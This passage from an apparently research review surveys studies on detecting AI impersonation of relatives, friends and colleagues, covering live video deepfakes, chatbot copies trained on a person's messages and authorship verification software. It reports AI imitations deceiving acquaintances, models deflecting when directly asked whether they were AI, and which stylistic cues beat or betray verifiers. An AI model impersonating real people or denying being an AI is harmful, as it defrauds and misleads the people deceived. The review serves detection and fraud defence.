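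Gestures could also help. If a husband rubs his neck while he thinks, a live face swap won't show the habit unless the impostor knows to copy it, though there is no behavioural evidence that people act on such a mismatch. The surroundings are a less reliable clue. An unfamiliar room is a reason for doubt if the caller claims to be at home, but not if he claims to be in a police station or a hospital.

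Video calls also make fakes harder to detect in some ways. The face may be small on a phone screen, and the impostor can blame a poor connection for a frozen picture or a blurred mouth, just as for a strange voice. Because people can recognise someone they know well from very little detail, a mother may see her son in a picture too poor to show the flaws in the fake.

No known experiment has tested whether people can tell, during a live video call, if someone they know is real. The Zoom interviews by Wenger and colleagues come closest, but the researcher using a cloned voice kept the camera off. A proper test would need pairs of relatives or friends, with the real person on some calls and an impostor using that person's face and voice on others. Until someone runs it, claims that family members would or would not see through a live deepfake are guesses.

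Engineers have started to build detectors that use the properties of live calls. The method in *DeepFake Detection in Dyadic Video Calls using Point of Gaze Tracking* (Kohler, Vijaykumar and Imtiaz, 2025) estimates from the video where the caller is looking on their screen. It also uses information about what that screen is showing, which a recorded clip doesn't provide. *Shaking the Fake* (2024) describes SFake, a smartphone detector that actively probes the call for signs of a fake instead of only analysing the picture it receives. In tests it was more than 95% accurate and took under five seconds. SFake might not be as accurate on a family's calls, given how badly other detectors did on home video.

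## Written messages imitating a friend or colleague

Someone reading a text message has no voice or face to judge, only the words, their timing and the account that sent them. The words can still offer evidence through surface style, which includes spelling, abbreviations, emojis and message length. They can also show stance and temperament, meaning what someone thinks and how they react, such as whether they joke when things go wrong. Shared memories are another kind of evidence, such as trips, people and quarrels that both sides know about. A fourth is conversational behaviour, or how someone responds to a message, for example by disputing it, half ignoring it or answering it point by point. In two experiments, people chatted with an AI imitating someone they knew. They took it for the real person 35% of the time in one experiment and up to 44% of the time in the other.

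### A game among friends

Wellyanto and colleagues adapted the test that Alan Turing proposed in 1950, in which an interrogator exchanges written messages with two hidden players and tries to work out which is which. In their Personal Imitation Game, the interrogator tried to identify a particular friend, who wrote naturally, while an impostor imitated that friend. All three spent up to ten minutes in a chat room discussing an invented emergency, such as a baby elephant stuck on the roof of a skyscraper. The rules forbade personal questions unrelated to the topic, so interrogators couldn't ask, for example, what they had given the friend for a birthday.

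The researchers first ran the game without AI, using ten groups of three students who knew each other well. Interrogators identified their friend in 17 of 30 rounds (57%), which guessing could easily produce. They had little to read, since a typical friend sent about 23 messages of seven words each. Even so, their confidence averaged 86% when they chose correctly and 72% when they chose the impostor.

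The team then built an AI imitation of the lead author. It drew on an archive of 434,085 messages that he had sent or received between 2013 and 2024, a personality questionnaire, notes on his writing habits and a 2,400-word autobiography. The team gave this material to a commercial language model, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, as instructions and examples, without any extra training. Twenty of his friends, all men who had known him for between two and 13 years, played in pairs without knowing that AI was involved.

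In the first round, the AI took the author's place and one of the friends tried to impersonate him. Neither player was the real author, so there was no correct answer. The interrogator chose the AI in seven of ten games. The second round was an ordinary game between humans, which kept up the pretence. In the third, each friend chatted with the author and the AI, but believed they were chatting with the author and their partner from the earlier rounds. They chose the author in 13 of 20 games, so the AI deceived them in the other seven, or 35%.

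A judge who sees the real person and the copy side by side has an easier task than one who sees a single player, so this percentage needs converting before anyone compares it with other experiments. The judge picks whichever player seems more genuine. The gap between the two impressions averages d′, the measure of sensitivity used throughout. Each impression varies separately, which makes the standard deviation of the gap √2 instead of 1. The share of correct choices therefore gives:

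d′ = √2 × z(share correct)

An accuracy of 65% corresponds to a d′ of about 0.54, which is low. The sample is so small that the true accuracy could lie between 43% and 82%, or a d′ between −0.2 and 1.3. That range runs from friends being unable to tell the author from the AI to catching the AI four times in five. The result against human impostors, seven wins out of ten, is at least as uncertain.

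The third round also had flaws that may have favoured the AI. The author was answering two friends at once, while each friend had a separate copy of the AI. All the friends had already chatted with the AI in the first round, and may have come to think of its manner as his. He had also built the system and recruited the friends.

The closeness of the friendship had no clear effect. In the games between humans, the group with the strongest ties got all three rounds wrong, while the two next closest groups got all of theirs right. One explanation is that an impostor who is also a close friend knows what to copy, which offsets the interrogator's advantage in knowing what to look for. That explanation doesn't apply when the impostor is an AI, but the strength of the friendship didn't predict whom the interrogator chose in those games either. With 20 games, though, only a very large effect would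 have shown up.

At the end of the session, the researchers asked the 20 friends whether any player might have been an AI, and six said they had suspected it. This is the closest thing to a measure of unprompted detection among people who know the person imitated, but it is probably too high, because asking the question invites suspicion and the researchers had no comparable figure for friends who had met only humans.

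An experiment with strangers suggests how high the false-alarm rate might be. Yan, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction*, put 786 people into small text chats, some of which included undisclosed AI teammates. Afterwards, participants labelled 32% of the AI teammates as AI, but also 28% of the human ones, so they could barely tell the two apart (d′ of about 0.1). If friends suspect each other as often, almost all of the six out of 20 could be false alarms.

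### Three-minute chats with a copy

In *IMPersona*, Shi, Jimenez and colleagues (2025) had 114 people chat for three minutes at a time with either someone they knew or an AI imitating that person. These judges ranged from acquaintances to close family of the 12 people who lent their identities and message histories. Each chat began with a topic, either general (does pineapple belong on pizza?) or personal (what was your best holiday?). After the chat, the judge rated the other party from "definitely AI" to "definitely human", gave a reason and was told which it was.

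The researchers compared eight versions of the imitation. Three were commercial chatbots that received a sample of the person's messages as a guide. The others used Llama, a small, freely available model from Meta, with extra training on the person's own replies. Most versions also had a "memory", a searchable summary of facts from the person's past messages. The judges took the real person for human in 70.5% of 285 chats, so they called someone they knew an AI in the other 29.5%. Using that as the false alarm rate gives a d′ for each version:

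| Version | Taken for the real person | d′ |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, sample messages and memory | 5% | 2.1 |
| o1, sample messages and memory | 13% | 1.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, sample messages and memory | 25% | 1.2 |
| Llama trained on 500 replies, with memory | 25% | 1.2 |
| Llama trained on 4,000 replies, with memory | 35% | 0.9 |
| Llama trained on all available replies, no memory | 42% | 0.7 |
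| Llama trained on all available replies, simple memory | 41% | 0.8 |
| Llama trained on all available replies, layered memory | 44% | 0.7 |

The 44% pass rate is more worrying than it looks, because even a perfect copy would pass only as often as the real person, which is 70.5% of the time. The best version got well over halfway to that. In the Personal Imitation Game, by contrast, a perfect copy would win half the time, because the judge has to pick one of two players. The judges' d′ against the best version was close to that of the author's friends, and about the same as that of strangers against voice clones in Barrington and colleagues' experiments.

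Llama passed more often when the researchers trained it on more of the person's replies, from 25% of chats with 500 replies to over 40% with all of them. The choice of chatbot mattered about as much, with Claude passing in 25% of chats and GPT-4o in 5%. The three fully trained versions are too close to rank, since each percentage has a margin of error of roughly nine points or more. With the layered memory, the average rating rose from 3.5 to 4.2 out of seven on personal topics and dipped slightly on general ones, but both changes are small enough to be chance. The researchers also noticed that the models sometimes forced a remembered detail into a conversation where it didn't belong.

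How often judges texted the person imitated predicted their success better than how close they were. Friends and even siblings struggled if they seldom texted the person. A brother who always phones his sister knows her voice well but has seen little of her writing. Something similar happened with voices, where students who had only heard a lecturer teach were confused by the sound of her laughing. Judges' experience with AI chat assistants also affected their success, but the version of the AI had the largest effect.

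The judges knew they might be talking to an AI, and they found out after every chat whether they had been. This gave them practice that the target of a scam would not have. Most were computer science students in their early twenties. People who have never used a chatbot would probably do worse.

### What gave the imitations away

When asked to explain their choices, people in both experiments often complained about style. The AI in the Personal Imitation Game tended to exaggerate the habits of the person it was imitating. One friend noticed too many emojis, and another saw the same greeting three times in the same format. A third knew that the person uses "let's gooooo" mostly at the end of a conversation, but the AI used it far too early. In the chats run by Shi and colleagues, the commercial chatbots were too polished or too eager. Claude got the abbreviations and casual phrasing right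 in a chat about dodging parties, but the judge still gave it two out of seven because the person would never have shown so much enthusiasm.

People also write differently to different readers. An early version of the lead author's AI that drew only on WhatsApp, which he used mainly with family, was polite and reserved, while one that drew only on Tinder was aggressively flirtatious. This difference could help people spot an impostor posing as someone close to them. A mother knows how her son writes to her, and an impostor working from his public posts or office email would copy how he writes to other people. Nobody seems to have tested how much this helps, and an impostor who had the son's messages to his mother could also copy how he writes to her.

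Opinions and temperament are harder to copy from examples. Guo and colleagues found that extra training on their volunteer's messages worked best for reproducing everyday chat, while looking up old messages worked better for opinions and preferences. Acquaintances found the versions that combined both the most convincing of the imitations. A version without extra training did very well with strangers, but acquaintances found that type among the least convincing. When asked about big cities and small towns, the volunteer chose big cities and gave a reason. The version without extra training gave a reasonable but generic answer, that it leaned towards cities but sometimes wanted the quiet of a small town.

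In the Personal Imitation Game, one friend became suspicious when he called the other player incompetent and got no reaction, because the author would have pushed back. Another expected the author to take more initiative. Wellyanto and colleagues think their instructions may be partly responsible, because they told the model to stay on topic. Different instructions might produce a more argumentative copy.

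Shared memories helped when they came up. One friend picked out the real author because he mentioned New Orleans, where they had been for a bachelor party. The AI had seen the same exchange but didn't use it. In another game, the AI mentioned an Egyptian temple in a New York museum, and the friend wasn't sure the author had ever been to New York.

A wrong fact does not always expose a copy. In one chat run by Shi and colleagues, a trained version without any memory wrote that it had bought an expensive camera and later sold it. The judge replied that they hadn't known about the photography, kept chatting, and rated the chat six out of seven for being human because the style was right. People don't know everything about their friends, so a judge who finds the style convincing can mistake a false memory for something they hadn't heard about. A later section covers deliberate questions about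 shared memories as a test of identity.

Some judges asked about current events, such as the latest Super Bowl halftime show, or about the other person's surroundings, and this worked consistently. Questions about current events probably work less well now, because the models in the experiment could not look anything up, and a current model with web access can. It still would not know the friend's surroundings, but it could invent them.

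The way the AI handled a conversation also made people suspicious. Friends of the author noticed messages that answered everything at once, repeated earlier points or dodged a direct question. The trained versions that Shi and colleagues tested would instead abruptly change the subject or their opinion. Reply speed did not help people detect the author's AI, which took about 25 seconds, almost exactly as long as the typical human player. None of the six friends who suspected an AI mentioned its speed.

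People gave these explanations after they had chosen, and the cues they named may not have helped them choose well. Of the seven friends who picked the AI over the author, five also cited writing style. Yan and colleagues found a similar pattern among strangers. Software could identify the AI teammates very accurately from their writing, but people relied on speed, fluency and a sense that the answers were scripted, which had little to do with which teammates were AI.

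All the models that imitated private individuals in these three experiments date from 2024. Newer models may well use fewer emojis and argue more readily.

### Earlier imitations

People who know an author's work thoroughly can fail to recognize an imitation of it. In *Creating a large language model of a philosopher*, Schwitzgebel, Schwitzgebel and Strasser (2023) gave GPT-3, an older model, extra training on 15 books and 269 articles by the philosopher Daniel Dennett. They then asked Dennett and the model the same ten questions, collecting one answer from Dennett and four from the model for each. Experts on Dennett's work tried to pick his answer from the five.

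The 25 experts were right 51% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The researchers had expected at least 80%. Readers of a philosophy blog, most of whom knew some of Dennett's work, did about as well, at 48%. Ordinary participants were instead asked to pick the answer of "the actual human philosopher", without hearing his name, and did little better than chance.

The experts did best on two questions about other philosophers, partly because of a superficial difference in names. Dennett called David Chalmers "Dave" and Jerry Fodor "Jerry", while the model almost always used their surnames. An outsider imitating a colleague's emails could easily make the same mistake.

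The experts did worst on a question about whether a robot could have beliefs. Only five of the 25 chose Dennett's answer, while 11 chose the same answer from the model. Dennett's reply seemed to conflict with some of his early work, and he later told the researchers that he wished he had added a sentence. People sometimes write out of character, and a judge who expects consistency may reject their real words. The experts knew Dennett mainly as an author, so their results are better evidence about imitations of published opinions than about imitations of private messages.

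At work, an AI may imitate someone whose writing employees often read but whom they rarely meet. In *Wade Test*, Choudhury (2024) trained an AI on a chief executive's past communications and asked the firm's employees to tell the AI's answers from the executive's. They correctly identified the AI's answers 59% of the time, somewhat better than chance.

The oldest of these imitations came closest to real life. Weitzman and Jeon (2021), in *CloneBot*, trained models on their own chat histories, mainly to suggest replies that a user could edit or send. They tested one model by letting it answer about a dozen people through Tyler Weitzman's iMessage account. Some friends knew about the bot, and one wrote that he could no longer tell whether he was talking to it or to Tyler. A few times, people did not realise they were talking to the bot until the researchers told them.

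Weitzman and Jeon did not count how often this happened or how many messages each person read, so the test gives no detection rate. But it is the only experiment here in which the messages arrived from the usual contact in the usual thread, among years of genuine ones. That setting removes most of the reasons a friend would have to look closely.

### Readers who are not looking for AI

Most people reading a message don't wonder whether an AI wrote it. In *Blissful (A)Ignorance*, Zhu and Molnar (2025) showed 647 American adults an email from a fictional person called Alex, which was a thank-you note from a close friend, feedback from a colleague, or an application for a job as a nanny or a data analyst. ChatGPT had written all of the emails. The researchers told one group that Alex had written the email alone, a second that AI had generated all of it, and a third that either was possible.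 They said nothing about AI to the fourth group.

Participants then rated Alex on ten traits, including sincerity and trustworthiness, which the researchers combined into one score with an average of zero. The score averaged 0.39 among people who believed Alex had written the email and −0.94 among those who believed AI had written it. The group that heard nothing about AI averaged 0.43, so they seem to have assumed that Alex wrote it.

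The group that had heard it could be either gave 0.13. If their score is a weighted average of the scores for a human writer and for an AI, the weight on AI reveals how likely they thought it was:

(0.39 − 0.13) ÷ (0.39 + 0.94) ≈ 0.2

Even when aware that an AI might have written the email, readers treated it as about four times more likely to be Alex's own work than an AI's. Yet 46% of them said they had used AI to write or edit a message in the previous two weeks.

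Dolan (2026) reports in *People remain “blissfully ignorant” of AI use in everyday messages* that a second experiment with 654 people, seven months later, gave the same result for a social media post, a dating profile and text messages apologising for a cancelled dinner. Molnar, summarising both experiments in The Conversation, wrote that people who often use AI were no more suspicious than those who never do.

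The researchers inferred suspicion from the ratings, so they could not distinguish readers who suspected AI but didn't care from readers who never thought of it. Such indifference is unlikely to explain much of the result, because people who knew about the AI rated Alex much lower. A bigger limitation in applying the result to families and friends is that none of these readers knew Alex. They had no earlier messages from him to compare, so they could not notice if he had suddenly become more formal or stopped making jokes. They could only judge whether a person might plausibly have written the email.

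People who know the sender have more information to judge a message by, but they may be less inclined to use it. Participants in the first experiment estimated that 42% of Americans had ever used AI to write or edit a message to someone, but that only 34% of their own friends, relatives and close colleagues had. The friends who played the Personal Imitation Game are the best available test of how much familiarity helps when people have no warning about AI. Fourteen of the 20 said they had not suspected an AI, even though the game had told them to look for an impostor.

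### When the real friend had help from AI

Many people use AI to write to each other, so knowing that AI wrote a message doesn't show whether the friend meant to send it. If a man asks a chatbot to soften an apology to his sister, the message is genuine even though it may read like a fake. A thief can also type a fraudulent message by hand from a stolen account.

The line between a friend's message and an AI impersonation is even less clear when the friend has given permission. Wellyanto and colleagues note that in August 2026, OpenAI released a plugin that lets ChatGPT read, search and send a user's Apple Messages. A friend could now let an AI with access to years of shared messages write a reply and send it from the friend's own account.

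The ratio used earlier to assess claims of recognition can also measure how strongly "this sounds like AI" indicates an impostor. In the experiment by Shi and colleagues, judges labeled 56% of chats with the best imitation as AI, along with 29.5% of chats with the real person, so that label was only about 1.9 times as likely when the other party was a copy. The real people in these chats typed everything themselves.

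Suppose that a chatbot writes a third of a friend's genuine messages, and that readers spot those as easily as the judges spotted GPT-4o, which they called AI 95% of the time. Readers would then call about 51% of all the friend's genuine messages AI, and the ratio would fall to about 1.1. The one-third is invented, but a smaller or larger share would also lower the ratio. An ordinary chatbot is easier to recognise than a model trained on someone's own writing, so a friend who relies on one can sound more artificial than an impostor who uses a trained model.

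AI writing help probably makes a message's style less reliable than its content as evidence of who sent it, because the software rewrites the style. A friend who uses a chatbot to phrase a request still decides what to ask for and usually supplies the names, dates and reasons. An unfamiliar tone is therefore weak evidence of impersonation when the message is about a real event that both people remember. A request that the friend would never make is much stronger evidence, even if the wording sounds natural.

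People disagree about whether a friend's use of AI is a slight. All the participants interviewed for *From Content to Strategy* (2026) had used AI for advice on communicating with others. When others did the same to them, a few saw it as a shortcut, and one called it perfunctory, but most took it as a sign of effort. One woman was close to tears when she found out that her mother had asked AI how to talk to her.

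*Are you an AI?* (2026), a study of clients who questioned whether their crisis counsellor was using AI, cites earlier evidence that people rate messages less favourably when they suspect AI, whether or not they are right. In that study, counsellors who acknowledged the doubt and reassured the client had markedly better outcomes than those who avoided it. The same approach would probably work between friends, and a person who has used a chatbot loses little by admitting it.

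Asking "is this really you?" can't settle who is writing, however, because the friend and an AI imitating them will give much the same answer. When judges in the experiment by Shi and colleagues asked outright whether they were talking to an AI, the models stayed in character and deflected the question.

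## How accurate authorship verification software is

When asking the sender doesn't settle who wrote a message, software can compare it with years of a friend's old messages, because an impostor's writing habits may differ from the friend's. Authorship verification means deciding whether the same person wrote two texts, while authorship attribution means naming the writer, often from a list of candidates. A mother who gets an odd message from her son's number has a verification problem, because her son is the only candidate and the alternative is anybody else.

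When the two texts being compared are each several hundred words long, the best programs correctly identify whether the same person wrote both about nine times in ten. Scam messages are often only one or two lines long, and few researchers have tested the programs on texts that short.

### Counting common words

The best-known simple method is Delta, which the literary scholar John Burrows published in 2002. It ignores what a text is about and counts words that people use without thinking, such as "the" and "I". The first step is to count how often each word occurs per 1,000 words in each text. The second is to standardise the counts, using the average and standard deviation for each word across a large collection by many writers:

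z(word, text) = (count in the text − average count) ÷ standard deviation

The third step is to take the difference between the two texts' standardised counts for each word, ignore the minus signs, and average the results over all n words:

Δ(A, B) = (1/n) × Σ |z(word, A) − z(word, B)|

A small Delta means that the texts use common words in similar proportions. Suppose Anna's sister has a large archive of Anna's emails and two new long emails that may not be from her. The invented counts below are per 1,000 words, with standardised values in brackets:

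| Word | Average of many writers | Standard deviation | Anna's old emails | New email 1 | New email 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 40 | 10 | 30 (−1.0) | 34 (−0.6) | 48 (0.8) |
| I | 35 | 10 | 50 (1.5) | 47 (1.2) | 30 (−0.5) |
| just | 5 | 2 | 9 (2.0) | 6 (0.5) | 4 (−0.5) |

For email 1, Delta is (0.4 + 0.3 + 1.5) ÷ 3, or about 0.73. For email 2, it is (1.8 + 2.0 + 2.5) ÷ 3, or 2.1, so email 1 is much more like Anna's writing. Email 1 has three fewer uses each of "I" and "just" than Anna's old emails, but "just" adds five times as much to Delta because writers differ less in how often they use it. Without standardising, the most common words would outweigh the rest.

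In real applications, researchers count a hundred or more different words. Burrows designed Delta to rank candidate authors, so using it for verification also requires a cut-off, which researchers can set with pairs of texts whose authors they know.

The method does not work on short messages. In a 20-word message, a single "just" is a rate of 50 per 1,000 words, which standardises to 22.5, while no "just" at all standardises to −2.5. Neither score helps in judging whether Anna wrote the message.

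### Newer methods

Some programs count short runs of characters instead of words, which captures spelling and punctuation as well as vocabulary. Others, such as the "impostors" method, check whether the disputed text is closer to the supposed author's writing than to similar texts by other people. Zeng and Nini (2026) tested this method and five others in *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods*.

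Neural verifiers learn what to measure from examples. The widely used verifier LUAR converts a text into a long list of numbers. Its developers trained it on Reddit posts so that posts by the same person produced similar lists and posts by different people produced dissimilar ones. To compare two texts, the program measures the angle between their lists and converts it to a distance. Gupta and Ishihara (2026), in *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, tested LUAR on Amazon reviews of about 700 words by 2,144 people. The average distance was 0.20 between two reviews by the same person and 0.37 between reviews by different people. The cut-off that best separated the two groups was 0.26.

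Language models can also verify authorship. The simplest way is to give a chatbot both texts and ask whether the same person wrote them. *Can Large Language Models Identify Authorship?* (2024) reports better results when the instructions direct the model to style and grammar instead of topic. A more reliable way is to train the model further on thousands of pairs with the correct answers. Kiefer, Balthes and colleagues (2026) did this in *When Writing Style Drifts* with Gemma, an openly available model from Google. Gemma beat the other methods when it had plenty of varied training data, but older methods did as well or better with a smaller training set. With Delta, anyone can also see which words produced the answer.

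### What the scores mean

The usual measure of a verifier is AUC, the area under the curve that plots hits against false alarms at every cut-off. It equals the chance that the software scores a randomly chosen same-author pair higher than a randomly chosen different-author pair, and ranges from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect separation. AUC also equals the share of correct choices when a judge picks the genuine item out of two, so the formula used for the Personal Imitation Game, d′ = √2 × z(AUC), converts it to sensitivity. LUAR's AUC of 0.96 on the Amazon reviews corresponds to a d′ of about 2.5.

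AUC gives no credit for admitting doubt. A second measure, c@1, does:

c@1 = (correct + unanswered × correct ÷ total) ÷ total

Suppose that software is given 100 pairs of texts, gets 70 right and 10 wrong, and declines to answer 20. Its c@1 is (70 + 20 × 0.7) ÷ 100, or 0.84. If it had guessed at random on those 20, it would have averaged 0.80. Software scores higher for leaving hard cases open than for guessing, which is what a family or a court would want.

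The PAN shared tasks, yearly competitions in which research teams run their verifiers on the same texts, use both measures. In 2021, entrants compared extracts of fan fiction about 21,000 characters long, and the best entry reached an AUC of 0.99 and a c@1 of 0.95. In 2022, the organisers paired texts of different kinds, such as an essay with a text message, and the best AUC fell to about 0.6, not far above guessing.

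*AuthBench* (Huang, Zhang and Cardie, 2026) is newer and has broader coverage, but its comparisons are easier. It collected 428,150 documents by 153,825 people in ten languages and tested 50 programs that had no special training for the task. The best verifier had an AUC of 0.968. Its equal error rate, the error rate at the cut-off where it wrongly accepts and wrongly rejects at the same rate, was 7.6%. The best of the older methods, which counted short sequences, had an AUC of 0.874 and an equal error rate of 21.3%.

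The different-author pairs in this test came from a pool that mixed all ten languages. Based on each language's share of the documents, only about 13% of those pairs would be in the same language, and software can easily tell that a Korean post and a Spanish one have different authors. Finding another text by the same writer among about 22,000 was far harder, and the best program put a correct match in its top five only 26% of the time.

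### Length, genre and time

*PersonalBench* (Sawant, 2026) tested LUAR on blog posts averaging about 200 words. Its AUC was 0.76 when comparing one post with another and 0.96 when comparing groups of five, so the additional text alone raised d′ from about 1.0 to 2.5.

Huang and colleagues tested much shorter texts. The best equal error rate was 4.8% for documents of more than 500 tokens (words or pieces of words), and 10.4% for documents of one to ten tokens. The mix of languages may explain most of the low error rate on the shortest texts. If nearly all the wrongly accepted pairs were in the same language, the software could have accepted as many as 80% of the same-language pairs written by different people. The true figure is somewhere between 10% and 80%, so a parent can't know from this test whether the software would help.

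Other researchers avoid the problem by discarding short texts or combining them. Kiefer and colleagues discarded everything under 50 words. Zeng and Nini combined tweets into blocks of 500 tokens and compared each block with 2,000 tokens of tweets known to be by the supposed author. A long conversation with an impostor might contain that much text, but an opening message about a lost phone will not.

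Kiefer and colleagues tested how genre and time affect accuracy, using more than 150,000 pairs of texts from a German fan fiction site where the same people write stories, reviews and forum posts. They report F1, a score from 0 to 1 that falls when software misses same-author pairs or wrongly matches texts by different authors. Half the pairs had the same author, so a program that always answered "same author" would score 0.67.

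The best scores were 0.89 for reviews, 0.80 for stories and 0.78 for forum posts. Software trained on stories or forum posts scored about 0.2 lower on reviews than software trained on reviews. Comparing a review with a forum post by the same person scored 0.77, and comparisons involving stories were harder. In English, the same approach scored 0.90 on pairs of tweets, so informal writing is not always hard to verify.

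Verification also becomes less accurate as a writer's style changes over time. The score was 0.90 for reviews written less than a year apart, but 0.69 for reviews written nine to ten years apart, which is hardly better than always answering "same author". The score for stories and forum posts fell by about 0.08 over the same period.

Relatives have better texts for comparison than most users of this software, because the messages on their phones are recent, of the same kind as the suspicious one, and written to the same person. But nobody seems to have tested authorship verification on family chat histories.

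### Deliberate imitations by AI

In authorship verification benchmarks, the pairs of texts by different authors mostly come from writers who weren't trying to sound like each other. An impostor is trying to sound like someone else, and language models make that easy to attempt.

Wang, Tripto and colleagues (2025), in *Catch Me If You Can?*, had six language models imitate more than 400 real authors, producing over 40,000 texts per model. For each one, the model received five samples of the person's writing and a summary of a genuine text by that person, and wrote its own version. Verification software then compared the imitation with the genuine text. On pairs of human texts, this software was right 88% to 91% of the time. Four of the models also wrote versions from the summary alone, without seeing any of the person's writing:

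| Type of text | Imitations accepted, five samples | Imitations accepted, no samples |
|---|---|---|
| News articles | 95–97% | 93–94% |
| Emails | 96–97% | 85–86% |
| Forum posts | 50–66% | 49–57% |
| Blog posts | 17–21% | 8–10% |

The first column is weak evidence that AI can imitate anyone's emails, because emails from a model that had never seen the person's writing still passed 85% of the time. That model could not have been copying the person's style, so the software must have been responding largely to subject matter, which was certain to match because of the summary. Samples of the person's writing raised the acceptance rate for emails by only about 11 percentage points, and giving the models ten samples instead of two made little difference.

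The imitations did much worse on blogs and forums, which are the closest of these genres to private messages. Wang and colleagues attribute this to informal writing being more varied and personal.

Zeng and Nini reached the opposite result for emails by controlling for subject matter. They asked GPT-4o to rewrite one person's passage in another person's style, using Enron emails, text messages and tweets. For three of their six verification methods, they also replaced most nouns, verbs and adjectives with part-of-speech labels, leaving mainly grammar and small words for the software to analyze. All six methods rejected most of the imitations. Results did not differ consistently across four ways of prompting GPT-4o, which ranged from a single sentence to having it draft several plans and vote on them.

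Some methods rejected the imitations more reliably than they rejected genuine texts by other people. Zeng and Nini attribute this to GPT-4o's vocabulary being too varied. People repeat favourite words and phrases, and the model repeated itself less than the writers it was copying.

Newer models have not clearly closed the gap. Gupta and Ishihara gave three reviews by each of 100 Amazon customers to six models released by January 2026, and asked the models to imitate each customer in a review of a different kind of product. LUAR accepted 32.5% of the imitations by Gemini 3 Pro, 2.5% by Claude Opus 4.5, 1.5% by Grok 4.1 Fast, and none by two versions of GPT-5.2 or by DeepSeek 3.2. Gemini's advantage came largely from copying. Under each set of instructions, its reviews contained about 700 sentences identical to sentences in the samples, while two halves of the customers' own reviews shared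 58. Someone who suspected that a message was copied in this way could search the chat history for its sentences.

In Sawant's tests with two openly available models, the imitations were less similar to the target's writing than strangers' writing is to each other's. Blog posts by two different people had an average similarity of 0.63, and posts by the same person had 0.76, but the main model's imitations scored only about 0.5 against the person they copied. The imitations did shift towards each author, since software could tell, with an AUC of 0.92, which author a model was copying, but the model kept a strong style of its own.

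All four experiments relied on instructions and samples, without training a model on the target's writing. They are therefore limited evidence about the most dangerous imitations, because the copies that most often fooled acquaintances in *IMPersona* came from a model with extra training on thousands of the person's replies. Gupta and Ishihara also cite Alperin and colleagues (2025), whose more elaborate attacks made verifiers accept the wrong author up to 78% of the time. A verifier that rejects messages from a casual scammer's chatbot could therefore still accept imitations made by a skilled scammer.

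### Why AI text stays detectable

Verifiers may reject many imitations because the text reads like AI, not because it differs from the person's own writing. Zeng and Nini suspect that the neural methods do this. Detecting AI text is still useful evidence, and it can work on very short texts.

Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2025), in *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language*, had nine openly available models imitate particular users in one-sentence replies to posts on X, Bluesky and Reddit. A classifier trained on AI and human replies told them apart at least 85% of the time when the models had only a description of the user. Accuracy usually fell when the models had samples of the user's replies, relevant earlier posts and, in some cases, extra training. With these additions, it was between 75% and 85% for the most convincing models, most of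 which had not been trained to follow instructions.

The models learned to use hashtags and emojis as people do, but differences in word length and emotional tone remained. They were especially poor at matching how hostile or warm people are online. Making replies sound more human also tended to move their meaning further from what the user had written, which limits an impostor who needs a message to make a specific request. Most of the models were small, though, and the classifier was trained and tested on output from the same models.

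Current chatbots detect longer AI text very accurately. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) found that Gemini 4 Carbon detected 97% of fully AI-generated documents and wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human ones. The documents averaged about 750 words. Verifying that a particular person wrote a text is a different task, which requires familiarity with that person's writing. In the same research, Claude Fable 5.2, given a single comment by a very active Reddit user, named the username 69% of the time, because it had learned those users' writing in training. Claude Opus 5.5 named fewer than 2% of writers it reported as unfamiliar. Most people's relatives are in that group, so a chatbot needs samples of a private person's writing to verify a message from them.

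AI detection also fails when the real person used AI. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?*, Baumler, Bao and colleagues asked 81 people to edit AI drafts of personal texts, such as wedding vows and apology letters, until the drafts sounded like them. Each person also wrote two texts alone. As measured by LUAR, editing moved the drafts towards the person's own style, but the finished texts were still closer to AI writing than to the person's unaided writing. Yet the participants rated both kinds of text as equally true to their style.

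The software probably overestimated the gap somewhat, because the unaided texts were written for different occasions. But a verifier could easily reject a sincere apology that its author had started with a chatbot. Baumler and colleagues say it is unclear whether readers who know the writers would notice the traces the writers missed.

### Software against people who know the writer

No study appears to have given the same messages to verification software and to people who know the supposed author, so it is unknown whether the software would be more accurate than a sister or close friend.

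Indirect comparisons favour the software, but they are unfair. In the Personal Imitation Game, friends picked the real author over an AI imitating him 65% of the time, equivalent to an AUC of 0.65, compared with the software's 0.96 on groups of blog posts. The friends had far less text to read and faced an AI built to deceive them. However, they could draw on the author's temperament and on shared memories, which the software does not use.

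The comparison with strangers is clearer. *Beyond pass or fail* (2026), which involved more than 3,800 human judges, found that people had more difficulty telling GPT-5's answers from human ones than they did with GPT-4's. When the models acted as judges, GPT-5 did better than GPT-4.

Murder cases are the only real examples where both relatives and language experts read the same impersonations. Zeng and Nini describe Jamie Starbuck, who killed his wife Debbie on a trip around the world and sent emails in her name to her family and friends for almost three years. He had noticed that she used a lot of semicolons and copied the habit. Forensic linguists later saw that he used them for a different grammatical purpose than she did, but they were examining the emails for an investigation, while the recipients had no reason to look closely.

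Running software on every incoming message would supply that attention, but like doubting every phone call, it would produce mostly false alarms. If one message in 1,000 is fake, the 7.6% error rate of the best verifier in *AuthBench* would mean about 82 false alarms for every fake caught. If a family used the software only on urgent requests for money, and one in six of those requests was fake, about 71% of its warnings would be correct. Both figures assume that the software works as well on a two-line imitation as on ordinary text, which the evidence on short messages gives little reason to expect.

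## Whether practice with fakes and warnings helps

Knowing a person is different from knowing what fakes are like. A grandmother can know her grandson's voice well without ever having heard a voice clone. Researchers have tried to teach people what fakes are like with feedback, labelled examples, lists of telltale signs and warnings. This mostly improved accuracy by a few percentage points, and in some experiments people became more suspicious without getting better at telling real from fake.

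### An online game, played in 2021 and 2026

The largest listening experiment on fake voices, reported in *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (Müller and Choong, 2026), is a game on a public website. It collected 35,532 judgments from 1,768 players on speech from 138 AI systems. In each round, players heard one English clip that was equally likely to be real or fake. They could replay it before answering "real" or "fake", and then the game showed them the right answer and a software detector's verdict. The game favored systems that had fooled earlier players over those that were easier to detect.

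Players caught 71.2% of the fakes overall, but the rate varied with the type of system. They caught 75.4% of the fakes from an older family of text-to-speech systems, 65.9% of those from systems that build speech piece by piece, much as a chatbot builds text, and 61.3% of those from commercial services. Combining the commercial figure with the players' overall false alarm rate gives a d′ of about 0.65, close to what strangers achieved with commercial clones in the experiments by Barrington and colleagues.

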